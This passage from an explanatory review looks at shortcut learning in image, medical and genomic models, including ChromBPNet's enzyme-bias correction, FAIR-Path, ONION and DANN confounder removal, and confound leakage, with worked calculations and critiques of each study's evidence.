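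Suppose that shape gives the right one of two equally common classes 75% of the time everywhere, while colour was right 90% of the time in training. In the new domain, colour is right in an unknown share $q$ of images. If the mistakes of the two are independent, they agree in a share

$$a = 0.75q + 0.25(1-q) = 0.25 + 0.5q.$$

We can measure $a$, how often shape and colour agree, without labels. If they agree in 30% of the new images, $q$ must be 10%, which means colour is wrong 90% of the time. Reversing the colour-based prediction would therefore give 90% accuracy. The original classifier would score 10% by following colour, and one that ignored colour would score 75%.

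Eastwood and colleagues proved that, given enough data, such a procedure can find the best predictor for the new domain if the stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known. This condition is demanding, because if the supposedly stable predictor uses colour even a little, its predictions will agree with colour too often and the procedure will give colour too much weight. The procedure also needs a batch of images from the new domain, such as a year of a hospital's stored X-rays, so it would not work for a phone app that classifies a single photograph.

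Some shortcuts persist after a shift without any such adjustment. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, 2025) studied shortcuts in an image's frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image. For each ImageNet class, they searched for a small set of frequencies, about 5% of the total, from which a network could recognise the class. They tried random sets of large blocks of frequencies, kept the sets that gave the lowest loss, and repeated the search within those using smaller and smaller blocks. They counted a class as having a frequency shortcut if a network recognised more than a chosen share of its images from these frequencies alone.

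Most of these patterns correspond to textures. An extreme case was "window screen", which ResNet-18 recognised in 66% of ordinary photographs of the class but 94% of filtered ones. This measure ignores other images mislabelled as window screens, so a network that answered "window screen" for anything with a fine grid would also score highly.

The team then compared classes with and without frequency shortcuts on several test sets. Classes with shortcuts did better on newly collected photographs, on photographs with noise, blur or simulated weather, and on images with small changes designed to fool the network. They did worse on paintings, cartoons and toys, where the texture is usually different or missing. The two groups differed little on sketches. Wang and colleagues conclude that common robustness tests can hide a reliance on texture, since many test sets that differ from the training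 data leave the texture intact.

Of the four networks for which Wang and colleagues report detailed results, a small transformer called CCT had the most frequency shortcuts. It was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at just over 80%, but scored 57.7% on the corrupted images, compared with ResNet-50's 48.9%. The researchers suggest that such shortcuts are harmless, or even useful, if the network also learns other features.

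However, the study did not remove any shortcuts. Classes with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognise, and CCT differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways. For some of these classes, the texture may be a core feature rather than a shortcut, as it is for a window screen. The study does establish that a high score on a shifted test does not rule out a shortcut, because the shift may have left the cue in place.

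### Surgical tools and lighting

Surgeons often remove a gallbladder with long instruments and a camera inserted through small cuts. Software can colour the video to show where cutting is safe and where it is dangerous. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) found that a network that does this had two shortcuts, the position of the tools and the lighting. Experienced surgeons usually keep their tools in the safe zone and point the light at it, so the network could find the zone from the equipment instead of the anatomy. If a trainee moved a tool into a dangerous area, the network might colour that area as safe.

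The data came from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries, but even this variety could not expose the problem, because surgeons everywhere put their tools in the safe zone. The team therefore tested consistency. They selected 23 short clips and, from each, 50 pairs of frames in which the tools had moved but the background had hardly changed. For each pair, they compared the network's two maps with the Dice score,

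$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|M_1 \cap M_2|}{|M_1| + |M_2|},$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the areas that the network assigned to a zone in the two frames. A score of 1 means that the areas are identical.

They pasted pictures of tools at random positions in the training images to break the link. The table shows the average score over the clips and the score for the least consistent clip.

| Training | Average | Least consistent clip |
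|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.873 | 0.668 |
| One tool pasted | 0.893 | 0.698 |
| Two tools pasted | 0.908 | 0.765 |
| Three tools pasted | 0.897 | 0.780 |
| Two black tool shapes pasted | 0.879 | 0.652 |
| New last layer | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| MARG-CTRL (a modified loss) | 0.897 | 0.714 |

Black shapes that covered as much of the image as real tools hardly helped, so the gain did not come just from hiding parts of the picture. Retraining the last layer did not help at all. Pasting is simple and needs no labels for the cue, but someone has to know that tools are the problem.

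To reduce the model's reliance on lighting, the team brightened random spots in the training images. Before this change, shining a simulated light into the predicted safe zone switched 5% of the "dangerous" pixels to "safe"; afterwards, it switched 1.5%. This is weaker evidence than the result for tools, because the test used the same kind of artificial bright spot as the training, whereas the tools in the test clips really moved.

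A network's maps could be consistent but wrong, so Protserov and colleagues also compared them with experts' annotations. Accuracy was about the same as before, or slightly better. We would not expect a large gain, because the cues still work in these test images. The results are encouraging because the network's maps now change less when a tool moves, and it is no less accurate on ordinary operations. In the opening calculation, it would therefore outperform the original at almost any $p$. But the team has not yet tested it on operations by less experienced surgeons, where the benefit should appear.

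### Demographic gaps in pathology

Lin and colleagues at Harvard Medical School studied four AI models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides. Using slides from 20 types of cancer, they found that the models performed unequally across groups defined by race, gender or age in about 29% of diagnostic tasks, as Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in men. In December 2025, the team published FAIR-Path, a method for correcting these disparities.

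FAIR-Path uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to some pairs of images and different ones to others. FAIR-Path's training emphasises differences between types of cancer and plays down differences between demographic groups. It reduced the disparities by about 88%.

This large reduction in the gap could come from better diagnoses for one group or worse diagnoses for the other. Suppose a model is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another. Cutting the 10-point gap by 88% leaves 1.2 points. The model could now be right for 90% and 88.8%, which would be a clear improvement, or for 81.2% and 80%, which would be worse for the first group and no better for the second. To judge the correction, a hospital needs the accuracy for each group before and after.

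The causes of the gaps also matter. According to Caruso, the team found that some groups had supplied fewer slides and that some cancers are more common in certain groups. The team also found that the models may use mutations to infer the type of cancer, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rarer. Only the use of group-related signals in place of the disease is clearly a shortcut. A shortage of slides is a different problem, and collecting more of them might help more than hiding the patient's group from the network.

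A stronger base model may also narrow such gaps. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes a 2024 study in which standard pathology systems performed differently across demographic groups, and larger pretrained models partly reduced the differences. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that pretraining can matter more than the removal method. A useful test would therefore measure how much FAIR-Path adds to the best available pretrained model at hospitals that supplied none of the training slides.

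## How are shortcuts removed from genomic models, and does it help?

Some tools for removing shortcuts from image classifiers, such as projecting out a direction or training a network to hide a cue, also work on genomic models. Testing whether the removal helped is harder. Developers usually train and test a sequence-to-function model on the same kind of experiment, or assay, with the same enzyme. A model that has learned the enzyme's sequence preferences therefore does well on the test, and a corrected model may do worse because it no longer predicts the part of the measurement that comes from the enzyme.

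A model can therefore get better at predicting an assay without getting better at capturing the underlying biology. To show that it has done both, researchers need evidence from outside the assay, such as where proteins bind, which variants matter, or how the model performs in a new population.

### Modelling the enzyme, then disconnecting it

In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) corrected for enzyme bias in two accessibility assays, ATAC-seq (which uses the enzyme Tn5) and DNase-seq (which uses DNase I). They began with an ordinary convolutional network that reads 2,114 bases and predicts the total number of cuts in the middle 1,000 and the profile, which is the share of those cuts at each position.

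They used attribution maps and TF-MoDISco to find the motifs behind each prediction. The motifs behind the total number of cuts belonged to known regulatory proteins. Several of those behind the ATAC-seq profile matched no known protein, and the most prominent resembled the sequence that Tn5 prefers to cut. DNase I's cutting preference showed up more weakly. The enzymes therefore affected where the cuts fell much more than how many there were.

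ChromBPNet adds a second, smaller network to absorb this bias:

1. Choose stretches of closed DNA with very few cuts. Regulatory proteins rarely bind there, so the pattern of cuts mostly reflects the enzyme.
2. Train the small network on these stretches. Its prediction for each position depends on only about 81 bases.
3. Check which motifs it has learned. If any belongs to a regulatory protein, choose stretches with even fewer cuts and train again.
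4. Freeze the small network and rescale its predicted totals to suit the main training data.
5. Train the larger network beside it, so that the two together predict the measured cuts.
6. Disconnect the small network and use the larger one alone.

In step 5, the two totals add up. If the small network predicts 20 cuts and the larger one 80, the combined prediction is 100, and disconnecting the small network leaves 80. For the profile, the model adds the two networks' scores at each position before turning them into probabilities. This is the same as multiplying their separate probabilities and rescaling:

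$$p_i = \frac{p_i^{\text{large}}\;p_i^{\text{small}}}{\sum_j p_j^{\text{large}}\;p_j^{\text{small}}}.$$

Suppose the larger network gives three positions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the small network gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The combined probabilities are 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43. The third position gets the most cuts because the enzyme prefers it, although the larger network ranks it last.

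Training puts little pressure on the larger network to learn this preference. The gradient of the profile loss with respect to the larger network's score at position $i$ is $n(p_i - q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the measured share of the $n$ cuts at that position. This gradient is close to zero wherever the small network already predicts the profile well. This is a useful form of gradient starvation, in which a cue that one network has already learned hardly affects the training of the other.

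On chromosomes left out of training, the two networks together predicted the cuts in K562, a leukaemia cell line, about as well as the ordinary network did. This is expected because the combined prediction still includes the enzyme's preference. The result shows that the correction does not reduce accuracy on a matched test, but it does not show that the model captures the biology better.

### Inserting motifs to check the correction

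To check the larger network, Pampari and colleagues inserted sequences that the enzymes prefer into many random background sequences and averaged the predicted profiles to cancel out the effects of the backgrounds. The profile responded to the inserted sequence when both networks were connected, but not when the small network was disconnected. This check is useful, but it could not detect preferences that the small network had missed, because the inserted sequences came from motifs that network had learned.

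The motifs of regulatory proteins allow a more independent check. A protein bound to DNA shields it from the enzyme, so fewer cuts occur there, and this dip is called a footprint. The team inserted the motif of the protein GATA1 into DNA sequences and ran them through a model of GM12878, a line of immune cells that makes no GATA proteins, so a correct model should predict no footprint. The uncorrected model predicted one, identical to the small network's prediction for the same sequence, and the corrected model predicted none. This is good evidence that the correction removed a false biological signal.

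The two assays also provide a check on each other, because they measure the same cells using enzymes with different preferences. The team compared the K562 profiles from both assays in 30,000 regions, using a distance that is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that don't overlap. The distance was 0.81 between the measured profiles, 0.58 between the uncorrected predictions, and 0.26 between the corrected ones.

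The first drop presumably comes mostly from smoothing, since measured cuts are sparse and noisy. The second comes from the correction, which did not make the profiles agree by flattening them. Some proteins still had deep footprints and others shallow ones, and the depths in the two assays had a correlation of 0.98. The footprints were also still narrower for DNase I than for Tn5, which Tn5's larger size can explain.

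Two older tools, HINT-ATAC and TOBIAS, correct the measurements before training. Networks trained on their output still showed traces of the enzymes in both motifs and footprints. ChromBPNet's developers ran this comparison using their own checks, but it suggests that correcting the data beforehand can leave enough bias for a network to learn.

### Binding sites, variants and populations

Pampari and colleagues compared ChromBPNet's attributions at CTCF motifs in a liver cancer cell line with those of a separate network trained on measured CTCF binding. The correlation was above 0.89, compared with 0.2 for TOBIAS's footprint scores. However, these attributions were for the total number of cuts, which the correction leaves almost unchanged, so the result supports using a neural network more than it supports removing enzyme bias.

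The team also tested whether ChromBPNet could find variants that affect accessibility. An earlier study of 70 cell lines from people of Yoruba ancestry had identified about 500 such variants, and the team mixed them with 50 times as many controls. The table shows how well each model ranked these variants above the controls, measured by average precision. A random ranking would score about 0.02. Enformer is the large sequence-to-function model mentioned earlier, and gkm-SVM is an older method based on short patterns of DNA letters.

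| Model | Measurements for this cell type | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| gkm-SVM | DNase-seq, 68 million reads | 0.19 |
| ChromBPNet | DNase-seq, 68 million reads | 0.43 |
| Enformer, published scores | DNase-seq, 68 million reads | 0.33 |
| Enformer, recalculated scores | DNase-seq, 68 million reads | 0.53 |
| ChromBPNet | ATAC-seq, 572 million reads | 0.54 |

The published Enformer scores summed changes over about 100,000 bases, which diluted the effect of a single variant. When the team counted only the nearest 2,000 bases, Enformer did better than ChromBPNet on the same DNase-seq data. ChromBPNet matched Enformer only with much more data from the other assay. Its performance is still impressive given that it has about 6 million parameters, compared with Enformer's 250 million.

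None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the correction, because the models also differ in design and training data. A direct test would score the same variants with the small network connected and disconnected, but the main results don't include one. The correction could well matter, because a variant that creates a site that Tn5 preferentially cuts would change the uncorrected profile even if it changed nothing in a living cell. Changes in the profile ranked variants at least as well as changes in the total.

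Researchers already rely on such predictions to interpret disease variants. In *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin and disease risk loci*, Weldy, Kundu and colleagues (2025) used ChromBPNet to predict how variants linked to aortic size affect different cells in blood vessels.

A mouse experiment supports one of ChromBPNet's predictions. The model predicted that a new variant, found in a patient with a severe developmental disorder of the nervous system, would reduce accessibility in certain neurons by 40%. In mouse embryos, the variant stopped the region around it from working in the forebrain, hindbrain and eyes. A nearby variant that the model had predicted to be harmless had no effect. The experiment provides an independent biological outcome, but it covers only two variants, and the uncorrected network might have made the same predictions.

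The model also worked across populations. Trained on cells from a donor of European ancestry, it predicted the effects of variants in people of African ancestry with a correlation of almost 0.7. Models trained on measurements from different ancestry groups also gave nearly the same variant scores, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. They agreed partly because they were all trained on sequence from the same reference genome instead of the donors' own DNA, so they had no ancestry-specific variants to use as a shortcut.

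### How much DNA can be read from a prediction?

In *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models*, Cakmakci and Li (2026) looked for a difference between predicted and measured profiles that ordinary accuracy scores miss. They trained a network to guess hidden letters in a DNA sequence from the remaining letters and the profile of cuts. The table shows how often the network guessed correctly in open regions of GM12878 cells. BPNet here is the larger of ChromBPNet's two networks, trained without the smaller one. AlphaGenome is a much larger model that predicts thousands of different measurements.

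| Profile given to the network | All letters hidden | 10–20% of letters hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% (chance) | about 45% |
| Measured ATAC-seq | about 50% | about 68% |
| Predicted by AlphaGenome or BPNet | 68–72% | about 99% |

The predicted profiles therefore reveal far more about the DNA than real ones do. This was true even for shuffled sequences, which contain little real regulatory information.

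This difference may not be a shortcut, and Cakmakci and Li recommend interpreting it cautiously. A prediction is an exact function of the sequence, whereas a measured profile is a limited sample of cuts. If a network raises the probability at a position from 0.100% to 0.101% whenever the letter there is an A, another network can detect that from the exact prediction. In a measurement with a few hundred cuts, noise would hide the same preference.

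The profiles from ChromBPNet's small enzyme network revealed about as much about the DNA letters as those from AlphaGenome and BPNet. The larger network alone came much closer to the real measurements on this test, but its profiles differed most from the measured ones in shape. Both results are plausible for a model that leaves out the enzyme's effects. They also show why resembling the measurement is an awkward goal for a corrected model. A measured profile reveals letters partly through Tn5's preferences, which the corrected profile should not contain.

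Cakmakci and Li also tried to reduce the difference without retraining the original model. They trained a "critic" to guess hidden letters from both measured and predicted profiles, then froze it and trained an editor to rewrite the predicted profiles. The main part of the editor's new loss is

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\text{KL}\big(c_i^{\text{measured}}\,\|\,c_i^{\text{edited}}\big),$$

where $M$ is the set of positions being compared, $c_i$ is the critic's probability for each of the four letters at position $i$, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For example, if the critic is 50% sure of an A from the measured profile but 99% sure from the prediction, the editor has to change the prediction until the critic is about 50% sure. Another part of the loss keeps the edited profile close to the measured one.

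The editor narrowed the difference for both AlphaGenome and BPNet but didn't close it. The edited profiles were also less revealing to new critics trained from scratch, so the effect was not specific to one critic. However, the edited profiles were less accurate in shape, especially in regions with many cuts. This may be partly because the team weighted regions by the square root of their number of cuts, so a region with 10,000 cuts counted 10 times as much as one with 100, instead of 100 times. A second version of the editor, which could also see some of the DNA, recovered part of the lost accuracy.

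The method makes predictions more like measurements in one respect and less like them in another. The evaluation covers how revealing and how accurate the profiles are, but not whether they locate binding sites or rank variants better, so there is no evidence yet about the biology.

### Separating laboratory effects from biology

Besides enzyme bias, a model trained on a large public collection may learn batch effects, because the collection combines experiments from many laboratories and years. In *Metadata-guided Feature Disentanglement for Functional Genomics*, Rakowski, Monti and colleagues (2024) used metadata from 2,106 such experiments to separate these effects from biology.

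Their network turns a DNA sequence into a list of features and divides the list into two halves. One half is for biology, such as the tissue or the protein that an experiment studied. The other is for technical factors, such as the laboratory, the year and the type of assay. The probability that sequence $j$ gives a positive result in experiment $i$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(s_j^{\text{bio}}\cdot w_i^{\text{bio}} + s_j^{\text{tech}}\cdot w_i^{\text{tech}} + b_i\big),$$

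where $s_j$ are the features of the sequence and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Separate small networks calculate the weights $w_i^{\text{bio}}$ from the experiment's biological records and $w_i^{\text{tech}}$ from its technical ones. The constant $b_i$ belongs to the experiment. The laboratory's name can therefore affect the prediction only through the technical half.

This alone would not stop both halves from containing the same information. The team therefore trained two more networks to predict each half from the other, and penalised the main network when those predictions were accurate. They then used a separate classifier to distinguish real pairs of halves from shuffled ones. Its accuracy was almost 90% without the penalty and 50%, the level expected by chance, with it. After training, a researcher can discard the technical half.

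The team tested the features on four tasks outside the original data. Two involved recognising enhancers, regulatory regions that raise gene activity, in the FANTOM5 and VISTA collections. The other two involved identifying variants linked to gene activity, from the GTEx project, and rare variants, from the gnomAD database. Variants are often rare because they are harmful. The table gives AUROC for the enhancer tasks and an odds ratio for the variants with the most extreme scores. This ratio would be 1 if the scores were uninformative.

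| Features | FANTOM5 | VISTA | GTEx | gnomAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 1.71 |
| Both halves | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.42 | 1.78 |
| Biological half | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.43 | 1.77 |
| Technical half | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.32 | 1.66 |

These tests are suitable because the enhancer labels come from other experiments and don't share all the biases of the training data. But the biological half did no better than the ordinary model on enhancers and only slightly better on variants, and Rakowski and colleagues report no margins of error. They conclude that biological features outperform both technical and combined ones. Their table supports the claim about technical features, but the differences between biological and combined features are only about 0.01, and the combined features did slightly better on gnomAD.

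The technical half also predicted enhancers fairly well. Two sets of features can be independent and still both be informative about biology, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that the technical half contains only laboratory effects. Also, if one laboratory supplied all the heart samples, no method could tell from these data alone whether a pattern came from the heart or from the laboratory. The experiment shows that a model can lose much of its technical information with little loss of performance, which is useful for interpreting the model, but it provides only weak evidence that the model captures biology better.

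### Cancer detection with planted confounders

Tumours release fragments of DNA into the blood, and these fragments can be sequenced. In *Bridging the Generalization Gap*, Liu, Kannan and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to detect cancer from them and deliberately added a confounder to the training data. They had blood samples from 520 patients with cancer and 214 healthy people. They divided the genome into 61,775 stretches of 50,000 bases and counted how many fragments in each sample came from each stretch.

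The first confounder was sex. The team removed about 90% of the men with cancer and 90% of the healthy women from the training data, so that most of the remaining cancer patients were women and most of the healthy people were men. A classifier can easily identify a person's sex from the number of fragments from the X and Y chromosomes.

The second was GC bias, which arises when laboratory and sequencing steps recover fragments unequally depending on their GC content, and which varies between samples. In this laboratory, fragments rich in A and T tended to be underrepresented. The team removed samples so that the strength of this effect predicted cancer among those that remained. This bias gives no information about the patient, whereas the GC content of a regulatory region can be part of its biology.

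They compared two remedies with ordinary classifiers. The first, ONION, finds the direction in the data that varies most closely with the confounder and removes it by projection, as in the image models. If $X$ contains the fragment counts and $c$ the confounder, both centred on zero, the direction is

$$w = \frac{X^\top c}{\lVert X^\top c\rVert}.$$

The second remedy is a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which has one output for cancer and another for the confounder. The layers that the outputs share take one step to reduce the error on cancer and another to increase the error on the confounder:

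$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{cancer}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\nabla L_{\text{confounder}}.$$

The confounder output is still trained to predict sex or GC bias from the remaining information. Neither remedy requires measuring the confounder in new patients, so a laboratory could freeze the classifier and submit it to a regulator.

The table shows the average AUROC on all test samples and on a subset with the same confounding as the training data. The last row shows results for a simple remedy that requires knowing the confounder. For sex, the team left out the X and Y chromosomes. For GC bias, they used a standard correction that estimates how counts depend on GC content and adjusts for it.

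| Classifier | Sex: all samples | Sex: confounded subset | GC bias: all samples | GC bias: confounded subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression with ONION | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| DANN | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression with simple remedy | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

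Ordinary logistic regression appeared perfect on the confounded subset but was only slightly better than chance on all the samples. A developer with only the confounded data would have seen just the perfect score. Both remedies greatly improved cancer detection when sex was the confounder. This result is better than most in this section because the label is the patient's diagnosis rather than another reading from the assay.

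Still, the simple remedies were as good as ONION and better than DANN, so the general methods are most useful when a developer has recorded a confounder but doesn't know which measurements it affects. For GC bias, DANN's gain over an ordinary network was small compared with the variation between repeats. The team added both confounders to one collection and tested on samples from the same collection, so the study doesn't show how well the methods would work at a new hospital with several unknown differences.

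### When removal creates a new cue

ONION's score of 0.68 on the sex-confounded subset is odd. A classifier that ignored sex should do about equally well on both sets of samples, as the one that excluded sex chromosomes did. One explanation is that ONION reversed the shortcut instead of removing it.

To see how this could happen, suppose that there are only two features. One is the cancer signal $y$ and the other is sex $c$, both equal to $1$ or $-1$, and they agree in 90% of the training samples. The average of $y \times c$ is then 0.8, so the direction that varies most closely with sex is proportional to $(0.8, 1)$. It includes much of the cancer signal, because cancer and sex are linked in the training data. After the projection, the only information left is

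$$0.78y - 0.62c.$$

A patient with cancer scores 0.16 if their sex fits the training pattern and 1.41 if it doesn't, so the classifier now relies on sex in the opposite direction. With a little noise, it would make many mistakes on people who fit the pattern and few on people who don't.

A reversed cue would also have helped on the full set of samples, where women made up 47% of the patients with cancer but 73% of the healthy people, so being female was a sign of health. Liu and colleagues report that the classifier's weights on the X and Y chromosomes were centred around zero after ONION. This is evidence against this explanation, but the X chromosome alone covers about 3,000 of the stretches, so many small weights could still add up. Testing men and women separately would help settle the question.

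ChromBPNet had a similar problem when Pampari and colleagues trained its small network on published measurements of naked DNA, which lacks the proteins that package DNA in cells. The enzyme cuts naked DNA somewhat differently, and this version of the small network had a stronger preference for A and T at some positions. The larger network then learned a strong preference for G and C, which it had not learned with the usual small network.

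The larger network probably learned this to compensate for a correction that was too strong. If the enzyme's true preference for A and T adds 0.4 to a position's score, but the frozen small network adds 0.7, the larger network can fit the data only by subtracting 0.3. When the small network is disconnected, that $-0.3$ remains as a preference for G and C, a new technical bias that looks like biology.

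Researchers often remove a confounder from genomic and medical data with confound regression, in which they predict each feature from the confounder and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted values. Hamdan and colleagues warned in 2023 that a nonlinear model can sometimes recover the confounder from these differences, a problem they called "confound-leakage".

Here is a small example. Two hospitals each supply 100 samples, and a certain microbe is present (1) in 52 samples from hospital A and 48 from hospital B. The microbe is almost useless for identifying the hospital, since the best guess would be right 52% of the time. Confound regression subtracts each hospital's average, with this result:

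| Original value | After correction, hospital A | After correction, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.52 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Both hospitals now have an average of zero, so a linear regression finds no link between the feature and the hospital. But a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the value, can identify the hospital every time. If most of the cancer samples came from hospital A, the tree can use the hospital to predict cancer. The normalised microbe counts in the retracted cancer study had a similar flaw, with exact values that revealed the type of cancer.

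Researchers can test for this leak by replacing the real features with random numbers of the same kind and repeating the whole procedure, including the correction. The random numbers contain no biological information, so if the final model still predicts the label on test data, the correction must be leaking the label.

### Relatedness in plant breeding

Relatedness is harder to remove than an enzyme's preference, because breeders often want to use it. Ubbens and colleagues had shown that a network could predict plant traits from the matches between plants' markers, without seeing the markers' values. In *Obscured-ensemble models for genomic prediction*, Saha, Morshedian and colleagues (2025) turned this experiment into a prediction method that uses the shortcut on purpose.

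In tests on 459 canola and 324 lentil plants, comparing each new plant with a random 5% to 20% of the training plants worked about as well as comparing it with all of them. Choosing the plants that had given the best predictions in training, instead of picking them at random, made little difference.

The team also tested where the shortcut comes from. Plants often inherit neighbouring markers together, so a match at one marker could indicate a nearby variant that affects the trait. If the hidden-value model depended on this, thinning out the markers should have harmed it more than other models. Instead, all the machine learning models lost accuracy in a similar way with fewer markers, and their accuracy changed little once they had more than about 1,000.

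This fits the idea that the models use overall relatedness, because a breeder doesn't need many markers to estimate it. If two plants match at 60% of their markers and the markers are independent, an estimate of that share from 32 markers would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and using 1,000 would reduce the error to 1.5 points. Saha and colleagues interpret the steady improvement with more markers as a sign of shortcuts in all the models, but this inference is weak because a model that estimated the effects of individual markers would also improve with more of them.

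To remove relatedness, a breeder could subtract each family's average from its plants' markers and traits, then train a model only on differences within families. But if every plant in one family carries a variant that raises yield, and no plant in another family does, the subtraction removes the variant's effect along with the families' other differences. Saha and colleagues did not try this correction, and they report no test on families missing from the training set, where a model that relies on relatedness would be most likely to fail.
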